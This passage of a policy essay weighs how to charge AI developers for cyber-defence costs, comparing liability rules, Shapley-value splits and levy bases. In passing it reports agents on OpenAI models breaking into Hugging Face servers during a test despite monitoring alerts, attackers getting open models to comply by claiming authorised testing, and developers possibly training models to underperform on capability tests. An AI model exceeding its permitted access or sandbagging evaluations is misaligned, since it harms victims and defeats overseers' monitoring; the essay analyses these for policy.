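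The suspicion is still relevant to who designs a levy, because large developers that wrote their own could choose a formula that was hardest on smaller rivals. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, also criticised Amodei's proposal, writing that the rules for AI "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

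A legislature could prevent this by exempting small companies and charging the others in proportion to their size. Such a levy would probably help newcomers, because only their larger competitors would pay it. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August Ferguson himself called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and saw greater competitive risks in chips, power and construction. If he is right, a modest levy would hinder newcomers far less than the cost of getting enough computing power.

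Charging developers of open models is harder, because a company that gives a model away earns nothing from most of its users. A charge per user or download could therefore exceed its income. Such a charge might also deprive defenders of a useful tool. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that an organisation can run an open model on its own computers, inspect how it works and keep sensitive data away from outside providers. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in defending them.

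Hugging Face also argues that Mythos owes its success to a whole system, including vast computing power and the software that directs the model to search for flaws and test them. Others could build comparable systems around smaller models, so a levy on only the companies that train the largest models would miss part of the hazard. Lawmakers could extend the levy to the companies that build such systems, but many of these companies also sell defence. If lawmakers exempted free models, the publisher of a dangerous one would pay nothing.

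The last worry is that developers would move abroad. They would have much less reason to move if a country based the charge on their sales there, wherever they trained their models. Superfund's tax on imported petroleum products works in a similar way. But a tax on sales raises nothing from a foreign company that gives its model away, and CSIS counts publicly available and Chinese models among the threats. The higher the levy, the more customers would switch to those models, so competition from abroad limits how much any one country can charge.

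## Who owes what once a capability has spread

Once several companies' models can help with the same attack, it is hard to say which developer should pay for the defence against it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful starting point because nobody disputes whose models did it.

### A break-in by one developer's models

Over three days, agents running on two OpenAI models executed commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

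A court would normally start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, a test called but-for causation. Hugging Face wouldn't have suffered this break-in if OpenAI hadn't run its test, so OpenAI caused all of it. OpenAI's prediction that many other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable is no defence for what happened in July. A driver who knocks down a garden wall still has to pay for it, even if another driver would probably have hit it a month later.

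Some users had left their Hugging Face access keys where anyone could find them, and Hugging Face's own software had flaws. A court might reduce OpenAI's bill because these mistakes contributed, but it wouldn't have to divide the bill among AI developers.

OpenAI might owe money even if Hugging Face had to prove carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to a cyber test, and the on-call team advised them that they didn't need to stop it.

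### Attacks with open or unknown models

In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers targeted at least 19 organisations and broke into 10 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). They used Cairn, a free tool that lets an AI model run a break-in. Of their 25 operations, 13 ran on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and 12 on models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. All of these models are open-weight. The attackers told them that the work was authorised security testing, and none refused.

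Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, suspect that the attackers were gathering intelligence for China. A victim would struggle to collect anything from them or from the developers. Causation is also less clear than at Hugging Face, because the attackers relied on familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords. Unit 42 thinks AI increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication. A skilled person without AI could probably have carried out any one of the break-ins, but couldn't easily have attacked 19 organisations within two weeks.

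None of the four companies that Frazier said dominate the market made the models used in this campaign, so dividing the cost would be harder than he hoped.

Investigators sometimes can't learn which model an attacker used. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that searches for other people's unprotected AI models and uses them to plan break-ins. Attackers can also use a stolen key to a customer's account with a commercial developer, in which case the developer's records would point to the customer.

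### How quickly open models catch up

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That estimate is for general ability, so the lag in cyberattack ability needs to be measured separately.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. The gap had narrowed, since open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten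 months.

The estimates vary with the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind on AISI's short tasks but more than seven months behind on its main simulated attack. CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, put the same model about eight months behind overall. More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This doesn't necessarily mean that the gap has widened again, because Barry used different tests from AISI.

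The lag also depends on how good an open model has to be before it counts. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI just before its planned open release. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack only once in ten attempts. But an attacker who can afford ten attempts needs only one to work. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance, at least one of the ten would succeed about 65 per cent of the time. (The simulated network had no active defenders, so the real odds would be worse.)

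Closed models keep improving too. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated network with much stronger defences in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The test had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake made it easier than AISI intended. Still, it suggests that even when many developers' models can threaten poorly defended networks, very few may be able to threaten well-defended ones. A fair scheme would therefore divide the cost of basic patching among many developers, and the cost of stronger defences among the few whose models made them necessary.

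### Four ways to divide a bill

Suppose a new AI capability forces defenders to spend an extra $100 million a month for a year, or $1.2 billion in total. For the first four months, only developer A has a model with this capability. Developer B then releases an open model that is just as useful to attackers. From then on, either model alone would make the extra spending necessary.

Under but-for causation, A owes $400 million. Without A, defenders would have saved the first four months' spending, but B's model would have forced them to spend the rest anyway. B owes nothing, because A's model would have made all the spending necessary even without B. Neither developer owes the remaining $800 million, although together they plainly caused that spending.

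When two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, American courts generally hold both liable, even if either fire alone would have destroyed the house. Under the same approach, A could have to pay the whole $1.2 billion if B had no money.

Market-share liability divides damages among companies according to how much of the product each sold. The California Supreme Court adopted it in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages, and Sindell blamed it for a tumour she developed years later. Around 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each had to pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove it hadn't made the pills.

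This worked for DES because different companies' pills were nearly identical, so a company with a tenth of the sales had created about a tenth of the danger. AI models vary much more. For example, only the developer of a closed model can ban an attacker. Market share by revenue is an especially poor basis for dividing the costs, because B's would be zero if it gave its model away. Each model's share of attacks would be a better guide, if anyone could measure it. Suppose that after B's release, attackers used its model three times as often as A's. A would then owe all of the first four months' costs and a quarter of the rest, which comes to $600 million, and B would owe the other $600 million.

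A legislature could also divide the cost by past contribution, as New York's climate law does with emissions. AI has no equivalent of a ton of carbon, but the number of months each model was available might serve as a rough substitute. A's model was available for 12 months and B's for 8, so A would owe 12/20 of the cost, or $720 million, and B would owe $480 million.

The fourth method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. It can divide costs just as well. It involves adding the developers to the calculation one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much each one adds to the cost:

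- If A comes first, it adds $1.2 billion, because its model alone makes a year of spending necessary. B then adds nothing.
- If B comes first, it adds $800 million, because its model makes eight months of spending necessary. A then adds the first four months, or $400 million.

Each developer owes the average of its two figures. A owes (1,200 + 400) / 2 = $800 million, and B owes (0 + 800) / 2 = $400 million. In effect, A pays for the four months when it was alone, and the two split the cost of the other eight months equally.

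| Method | A owes | B owes | Neither owes | Collected if B can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for causation | $400 million | $0 | $800 million | $400 million |
| Market share, by revenue | $1,200 million | $0 | $0 | $1,200 million |
| Market share, by attackers' use | $600 million | $600 million | $0 | $600 million |
| Months available | $720 million | $480 million | $0 | $720 million |
| Shapley value | $800 million | $400 million | $0 | $800 million |

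The Shapley value is probably the fairest of these methods. It covers the whole bill, treats the developers equally for the months when their models were equally dangerous, and doesn't require anyone to trace individual attacks. It is also less sensitive to disagreements about the lag. If B had taken seven months to catch up instead of four, A would have owed $150 million more under the Shapley value, for a total of $950 million, but $300 million more under but-for causation.

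This method can still go wrong if it counts the same model twice. Suppose another company publishes a lightly modified copy of B's model on the day B releases it. Three developers would then share the cost of the last eight months, and A's bill would fall to about $667 million, although defenders would be no safer. A law using this method would have to count the original and its copies as one model.

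### What the first mover owes

The first developer to reach a capability can argue that it only brought forward costs that were coming anyway. There is some evidence for this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, where Lambert (2026) judged that the open GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos. Lambert says he isn't a cybersecurity expert, and Barry's estimate gives some reason for caution, but few people doubt that an open model that strong was coming. Without Mythos, curl's maintainers would probably have faced a similar flood of reports within a year.

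How much this reduces the first mover's bill depends on what defenders are paying for. In the example, A's but-for share was $400 million because the cost recurred every month for as long as somebody's model could help attackers. But defenders have to clear a backlog of old flaws only once. If the whole $1.2 billion were for a backlog, they would have had to spend the same amount four months later without A. A would have cost them only four months' interest, about $20 million at 5 per cent a year, plus any extra cost of rushing the work. Real defence involves both kinds of cost, so A's but-for share would fall between those figures.

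The first mover may also help its rivals to catch up. They can see from a successful model what is possible and train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. The Decoder has suggested that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at the hardest cyber tasks. Suppose that B copied A in this way, and that without A, B's model would have arrived only after nine months. B alone would then have caused three months of spending, or $300 million. A's but-for share would rise to $900 million and its Shapley value to $1.05 billion, leaving B with $150 million.

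Another reason to count copying against the first mover is that, under both methods, A owes less if rivals catch up sooner, which gives it a financial reason to be careless about protecting its model. A law could remove this incentive by treating a stolen copy of A's model as A's own. Treating distilled models the same way would be harsher, because a developer that sells access to its model can't completely prevent distillation.

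However, a careful first mover can reduce defence costs. Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos before comparable open models existed, and some of them used that time to fix flaws. Suppose A did the same, and this cut defence costs from $100 million to $70 million a month from the fifth month onwards, saving defenders $240 million over the year. Under the Shapley value, B would still owe $400 million, but A's bill would fall by the full $240 million, to $560 million, which gives A a good reason to warn defenders early.

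All of these adjustments depend on guesses about a world in which A never released its model. A legislature could avoid case-by-case arguments about this by setting a standard lag. For example, it could charge the first developer for the first six months, then divide later costs equally among all developers whose models pass the same test. Six months is within the range of the measured lags, and regulators could revise it as new measurements arrive. Some developers would pay slightly too much and others too little, but much less of the money would be spent on lawyers and economists.

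### Reaching open-weight and foreign developers

Fair shares don't help much if B can't or won't pay. Its $400 million becomes an orphan share, which defenders must cover unless A, other developers or taxpayers do.

An American law could charge Google and OpenAI for their open-weight models as easily as for their closed ones. But the strongest open models of 2026 have mostly come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu, which would be harder to charge.

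Foreign developers that publish free models often sell access to them as well. A government could require them to pay as a condition of selling in its country. Cloud companies that run open models for paying customers have offices and bank accounts within the government's reach, so it could charge them too. Neither measure would affect an attacker who runs a private copy, but the government could still raise money from the model's ordinary users.

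The drawback is that ordinary users include defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. The company had to use open models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. A modest charge would do much less damage than a ban, but it should probably exempt security work.

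Governments have the most influence before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Moonshot offered access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment between those dates, so regulators can test at least some open models before release. A country could require any developer that does business there to pay a deposit if its model failed such a test. A company with no business in the country could ignore the demand, and somebody else would have to pay its share.

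### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

Developers of closed models already hold useful evidence in their logs, which record what customers asked and how the model answered. Anthropic has used such information to ban and report accounts whose activity could have supported the development of biological weapons. A law could require developers to keep these records for a fixed time and give investigators access after a serious attack. But logs don't exist for private copies of open models, and they can't show whether an attacker would have succeeded without the model.

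It would also help if developers had to report serious containment failures to the same body that received reports from victims, because that body could then routinely compare the two. Hugging Face announced the July break-in on the 16th. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already noticed the theft and replaced two of the credentials, and it had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The connection was fairly obvious once the companies compared their findings.

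It is hard to identify a model from the traces it leaves on a victim's system. In the best-documented criminal cases of 2026, investigators relied on the attackers' mistakes. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports that the security company could tell which models the groups had used because all four had left their servers open to the public.

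Such cases are a poor basis for dividing costs. The four groups mostly used Claude, whereas the Cairn attackers ran all 25 of their operations on Chinese open models. A regulator who relied on the first investigation would charge Anthropic most of the cost, while one who relied on the second would charge it nothing. More cases would improve the estimate but would still leave out attackers careful enough to hide their tools.

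Regular testing avoids this problem. If an independent institute gave every major model the same cyber tests soon after its release, it could record the date on which each developer first had a model that passed. Those dates are most of the input to the Shapley calculation. Developers would still argue about the pass mark, since Kimi K3 would pass a test that required one success in ten attempts and fail one that required five. But regulators could set the pass mark once, in advance, instead of debating it after every attack.

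## What to charge: revenue, computing power, tokens or capability

Regular capability tests could help divide defenders' past costs among companies. An annual levy also needs a base, the quantity the government uses to calculate each company's charge. New York has passed a law that charges frontier developers, but it doesn't name a base.

### New York's missing formula

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Its strictest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers may not build, release or run such models in New York unless they have registered and paid their share of the cost of administering the act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes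 effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The charge pays only for supervision, so none of it would go to software maintainers or victims of attacks.

Each developer owes a "pro rata" share, but the act doesn't specify what the share is proportional to. Suppose supervision costs $12 million a year and six developers qualify. If they paid equally, each would owe $2 million. If they paid in proportion to revenue, a developer with half of the group's total revenue would owe $6 million.

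The office that supervises developers, part of New York's Department of Financial Services, can make rules on how the charge is calculated. By November 2026 it had opened a portal where developers could register. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a guide for companies from later that month, explains the deadlines in detail but mentions the charge only to warn that "assessment payments also require attention". The department had apparently not yet published a formula.

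The best clue to how the New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) might charge AI developers is how it already charges cryptocurrency firms. Perkins Coie's *NYDFS Implements Virtual Currency Assessments Rule* explains that the department splits the cost of examining firms evenly among them. It divides the cost of ongoing supervision by size, half according to the customer assets each firm holds and half according to its number of transactions. An AI version might use revenue and users instead.

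Perkins Coie notes that the legislature let the department charge cryptocurrency firms in whatever proportions it considered "just and reasonable". The RAISE Act has no such phrase, which may leave developers more room to challenge the formula. They could dispute how revenue is measured, for example. If the office counted affiliates' revenue, as the act's $500 million threshold does, Google would pay largely because of its advertising business, while Anthropic would pay almost entirely because of AI.

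### The European Union's fee for online platforms

A European case shows how such a challenge can succeed. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, the European Commission charges the largest platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. Each year it estimates its costs and divides them among the companies, mainly according to how many people in the EU use each service. No company owes more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide profit from the previous year. Meta objected that loss-making companies therefore pay nothing, however many users they have, and that profitable ones must make up the difference. An AI developer that spent all its income on computing power would escape a fee with the same cap.

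On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled, on procedural grounds, the fees that the Commission had set for Meta and TikTok. The Commission had put its method of counting users in its decisions to individual companies. The court considered the method an essential part of the fee, because each company's bill depends on it. It ruled that the Commission should have adopted the method as a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament and national governments can block. The court left the fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

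The ruling doesn't bind New York, but the state would be wise to publish its formula as a formal rule before it sends the first bills.

### What a good base has to do

A fee for supervision only has to cover the supervisor's costs fairly. A levy for defence should also rise with the danger that a company's models create. Officials have to be able to measure what the levy is charged on and check what companies report. A company shouldn't be able to cut its bill by rearranging its accounts, because that leaves everyone else just as exposed. The levy also shouldn't burden newcomers more than established rivals, unless the newcomers' models are more dangerous.

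It also matters who finally bears the cost, because the company that sends the payment can raise its prices. In a competitive market, the customers' share depends on how strongly sellers and buyers react to a change in price:

customers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by 1 per cent. If supply has an elasticity of 2 and demand has an elasticity of 1, customers bear 2/3 of a charge on each sale. If customers can easily switch to free models, demand might have an elasticity of 4, and customers would bear only 1/3. These shares are rough estimates because a few large developers dominate the market.

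Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, an American research group, warns in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) that consumers would ultimately pay a special tax on AI. He thinks countries should extend value-added tax to more digital services instead. He is probably right that customers would bear part of a charge on sales or tokens. But a charge on an already trained model wouldn't raise the cost of serving each additional customer, so shareholders would bear more of it at first, though it might discourage the developer from training the next model.

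### Revenue

Revenue is the easiest base to measure because companies already record it for investors and tax authorities. It is also related to ability to pay. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a developer that releases a dangerous model for free might owe nothing.

The levy that the Australian Academy of Science proposed in October 2026 would apply to the revenues of AI providers, data-centre operators and hyperscalers (companies that rent out computing power on a huge scale). These companies often buy from one another, so the levy could apply to the same money several times. Suppose a customer pays an AI provider $100, the provider pays a cloud company $60, and the cloud company pays a data-centre operator $30. At 2.5 per cent, the three companies would owe $4.75 in total, while a single company that did all three jobs would owe only $2.50. Unless the law let companies deduct what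 they pay one another, the levy would favour large companies that own the AI model, the cloud service and the data centre.

The Academy modelled its plan on Australia's levies for rural research. Farmers pay a levy on each head of cattle they sell, for example. The money funds research for their own industry, and the government adds to it. A cattle farmer can therefore expect some benefit, such as healthier animals. AI companies might benefit from the national computing facilities and research that the Academy wants to fund, but they would get back much less from a levy that paid for hospitals' and water companies' defences. The rural levies are a useful model for collecting money from an industry, but they don't justify making an industry pay to protect other people.

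### Tokens

A bill in the House of Representatives would tax major AI companies on either their tokens or their revenue, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). They would owe 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever was greater. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in fields such as housing construction, child care and care for the elderly.

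The token charge would be higher than the revenue charge only if a company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its revenue, which can't happen if it sells them all at full value. Suppose a company sells $1 billion of AI services and gives away or uses internally another $1 billion worth. If the law counted the full $2 billion, the company would owe $40 million on tokens and $30 million on revenue. A token charge could cover a developer's internal use of its models, which a revenue charge misses. OpenAI's agents were working internally when they broke into Hugging Face. But a token charge would also cover the free access that developers give to defenders, unless lawmakers exempted it.

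Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an economist who heads the American Action Forum, doubts that anyone could define a token well enough to tax it. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," he told Bloomberg Government. Developers do count tokens, since they bill customers per million tokens. Comparing tokens is harder, because different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of them, and a token from a small, cheap model costs far less than one from Mythos. A fixed charge per token would be a larger share of the cheap model's price, and it would encourage developers to put more text into each token.

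Tokens are so cheap that even a tiny fixed charge on each one can exceed its price. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, proposed a tax of "a fraction of a cent" on each unit of data that large AI companies process. If that meant a hundredth of a cent per token, the tax would be $100 per million tokens, or four times what Anthropic charges for text sent to Mythos. The House bill avoids this problem by taxing the tokens' value.

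Neither version of a token charge is a good measure of danger. A class of students summarising novels could use more tokens than a criminal who finds one flaw in a hospital's network. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no company counts the tokens.

### Computing power and electricity

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to create a model, is more closely related to what the model can do. A regulator could also estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. For example, 30,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass New York's threshold of 10²⁶ in just under 100 days. The regulator could check the reported figure against the developer's records of chip purchases, cloud contracts and power use.

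Computing power becomes a less reliable measure of capability as training methods improve. If developers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the operations, a charge per operation will raise half as much money for the same danger. Developers can also use distillation to copy a larger model's abilities with less computing power. To account for this, New York's original law would have covered distilled models if computing costs exceeded $5 million, compared with $100 million for ordinary frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

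The final act has no such rule for distilled models. It does add the operations used in later fine-tuning to those used in the original training, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that lawmakers also replaced a definition of large developers based on computing with the $500 million revenue threshold. Computing power now determines which models the act covers, and revenue determines which developers have the extra duties and pay the assessment.

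Computing power is probably best used as a threshold, which only has to separate the likely frontier models from the rest, whereas a levy base has to be roughly right for every model above the line. A charge on training would also be hard on newcomers, who would owe it before they had sold anything, while an established company could pay out of existing sales.

Electricity is easier to measure, since data centres already have meters. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, has called for taxing AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use and investing the proceeds in workers, according to Osmonbekov. Such a charge would encourage companies to use less power and might be a sensible way to pay for new power lines, but training compute is a better base for a defence levy. A popular model uses most of its power to answer ordinary questions, and a chip that does the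 same work with half the electricity would lower the charge without making the model safer. Developers could also avoid the charge by serving the same customers from data centres in another country.

### Shares in the company

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, would take payment in shares. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require a company with 100 shares to issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. Whenever the company later issued shares to anyone else, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury. The bill would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, the chips that go into them, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury would adjust the 10²⁵ threshold each year as training became more efficient. This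 scope is much broader than Osmonbekov suggests in describing the tax as one on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

Existing shareholders would bear most of this tax, since it adds nothing to the cost of serving a customer. It is hard to avoid, because buying back shares wouldn't reduce what a company owed. But the rule on new shares could block useful investments. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, already half-owned by the Treasury, wants to sell $10 billion of shares to build a data centre that would add $15 billion to its value. The Treasury would receive another $10 billion of shares free. The company would issue $20 billion of shares for a gain of $15 billion, so its existing owners would lose money and probably refuse. They would benefit only from projects that added more than twice their cost. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, since borrowing doesn't trigger the rule.

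Shares are also an awkward way to pay for defence, which needs cash quickly. The bill would let Congress spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, less the fund's running costs, but no payment could require the fund to sell its shares. So the cash would come mainly from dividends, which fast-growing companies often don't pay.

The government would, however, gain votes and seats on each company's board, with instructions to use them to promote public safety, among other goals. That influence might do more to prevent a dangerous release than any other charge here, but only if the government's representatives understood the danger and cared more about it than about the value of the shares.

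None of these laws and proposals would pay for defence:

| Law or proposal | Base | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Not specified | Supervision of frontier developers |
| EU Digital Services Act | Users, with a cap based on profit | Supervision of large platforms and search engines |
| Australian Academy of Science | Revenue | National computing and AI research |
| House token-tax bill | Value of tokens or AI revenue | Jobs |
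| Warren | Partly data centres' energy use | Investment in workers |
| Sanders | Newly issued shares | Payments to the public, health care, education and housing |

Most of these bases were proposed as ways to share the gains from AI, so it would be a mistake to reject them simply because they don't measure danger. But a legislature that used one for a defence levy would need another way to reward developers for taking care.

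### Capability and incidents

Charging for measured danger is the most direct way to reward care. A developer would owe more for a model that scored higher on independent tests of abilities such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. New York is building some of the expertise this requires. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced AI systems. Illinois will require independent safety audits from 2027.

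New York's act already requires large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. These would be a bad basis for a levy, because a developer could lower its bill by defining danger more narrowly. A levy on capability would have to use the same tests for every developer.

The tests should cover a model both with and without its safeguards. A levy based only on what a model can do without safeguards would give Anthropic no credit for those that keep most users from attacking anyone with Mythos. For an open-weight model, the levy should be based on the result without safeguards, because users can remove them.

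If the charge depended on capability test results, developers would have a reason to make their models do badly. They could train a model to refuse the test questions, or release an improved version just after the test. Testers could reduce this problem by keeping their questions secret, trying to get around refusals and retesting without warning. They would still miss some abilities, and someone would have to decide how much to charge for each ability.

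Basing a levy on incidents avoids that guesswork because the harm has already happened. A government could raise a developer's levy after a serious incident, much as a car insurer raises a driver's premium after a crash. But the worst incidents are rare. New York's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face probably wouldn't count unless OpenAI's models had deceived their developer in that way. A levy based on these incidents would raise almost nothing in most years.

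Raising a developer's levy for each incident it reports would also discourage honest reporting. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million the first time it fails to report an incident. If reporting an incident added $5 million to the levy, a developer might decide to hide it. The state could charge $10 million for incidents it learned about from somebody else. With the maximum fine, a developer caught hiding an incident would then owe $11 million, so hiding it would be cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery was below about 45 per cent.

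### Two developers with equal revenue

An invented example shows how much the choice of base matters. Two developers, North and South, each earn $10 billion a year, and the government wants to collect a total of $300 million from them. North used twice as much computing power as South to train its model, which writes office documents and is little use to attackers, while South's model can take over well-defended networks. Independent testers give North's model one point for danger and South's five.

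| Base | North owes | South owes |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $150 million | $150 million |
| Training compute | $200 million | $100 million |
| Danger points | $50 million | $250 million |

The two companies pay the same under a revenue charge, but under a computing charge the safer one pays twice as much as South. South pays more only when the charge is based on danger points.

Even a levy based on danger can weaken the incentive it is meant to create. Suppose South adds safeguards that cut its score from five points to two. If the government still needs $300 million, it will divide that by three points instead of six. South's bill falls by only $50 million, to $200 million, and North's doubles to $100 million although North has changed nothing. If the government instead charges a fixed $50 million per point, South saves $150 million and North's bill stays the same. The government collects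 only $150 million in total, which is enough if the safeguards have halved the cost of defence.

Dividing a fixed budget is reasonable for an office like New York's, whose costs depend mostly on how many developers it supervises. A fixed price per point is better for a defence levy, but the total could be more than a small company can pay. A start-up with $100 million in sales and a model as dangerous as South's would owe $250 million. If the points measure the harm well, the start-up shouldn't release that model, at least until it has better safeguards, but if the testers have overestimated the danger, the levy would remove a useful competitor.

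## How large the contributions should be

After choosing a levy base, a legislature still has to decide how much to raise. It could base the amount on the cost of a particular defence programme, the extra harm that AI models will cause, or what developers can afford. The information needed for each method is hard to get, and a wrong guess can change the bill by a factor of ten or more.

### The cost of a defence programme

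The most concrete method is to list the work that defenders need to do and charge developers what it costs. This requires a clear goal, a price for each task and an estimate of how long the work will last, but not a forecast of the number of attacks.

Britain's recent spending shows what some defences cost. The Cabinet Office announced the table's £90 million item in April 2026. The other items come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026).

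| Purpose | Public money |
|---|---|
| National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve cyber defences | £60 million |
| A centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy | £70 million |
| Cyber resilience, including that of small and medium-sized businesses | £90 million over three years |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats | £100 million |
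| Monitoring for pathogens, and medical countermeasures | £65 million |

These figures show what ministers agreed to spend, which may be much less than the country needs. They also mix defence with other aims. The Cyber Shield's £60 million includes a £25 million fund to support British AI and security companies. The last item covers developing medicines as well as monitoring pathogens, so it isn't the price of monitoring alone. The figures are also hard to add up, because some probably overlap. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £154 million for cyber defences, which probably overlaps with the first two items, and another £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

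Developers are already contributing to one of these projects. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the lab has up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, of which up to £200 million is access credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. If running costs are 40 per cent of the credits' face value, as in the earlier example, the credits would cost the two companies up to £80 million. A law that let developers deduct such gifts from a levy would have to specify whether to count them at face value or at cost.

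The cost of fixing open-source software can be roughly estimated. At $125 an hour, the rate IBM and Red Hat assumed, a full-time engineer costs about $250,000 a year. Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 projects, so one engineer for each would cost $170 million a year. Estimating the cost per flaw gives a similar answer. If 94 per cent of the almost 38,000 possible flaws on Anthropic's list are real, and each takes between 20 and 80 hours to fix, fixing them all would cost between $90 million and $360 million. The hours are guesses, and future models will presumably add to the list.

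Installing the patches would cost far more. IBM and Red Hat estimated a cost of $712.5 million for a single hypothetical flaw, so a hundred equally widespread flaws would cost about $71 billion. A programme to secure open-source software could therefore cost $170 million if it pays only maintainers, or several hundred times more if it also pays operators. Since most operators can pay for their own patching, the smaller programme is the better starting point.

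The same problem arises with water companies. If a government wanted to help 10,000 small ones, hiring one security engineer for every ten companies would cost $250 million a year, while hiring one for each company would cost $2.5 billion.

This method fails when nobody knows what the work will be. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that flaws called PHP2Shell pushed government websites across Europe offline in October. The same week, Britain's AI minister said AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. A detailed budget from the summer could hardly have allowed for either. The estimates may also be biased, because the body that spends the money benefits from a high figure and the developers benefit from a low one. An independent auditor could check the prices, but would find it harder to check whether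 the list of tasks was sensible.

### The expected extra harm

A corrective charge has to reflect the harm that models add. For cyberattacks, the calculation is:

extra harm = (attacks with AI × average loss with AI) − (attacks without AI × average loss without AI)

Governments can measure the harm from attacks at least roughly, by counting them and asking victims what they lost, but they can't observe what would have happened without AI, so the second half of the formula is always an estimate.

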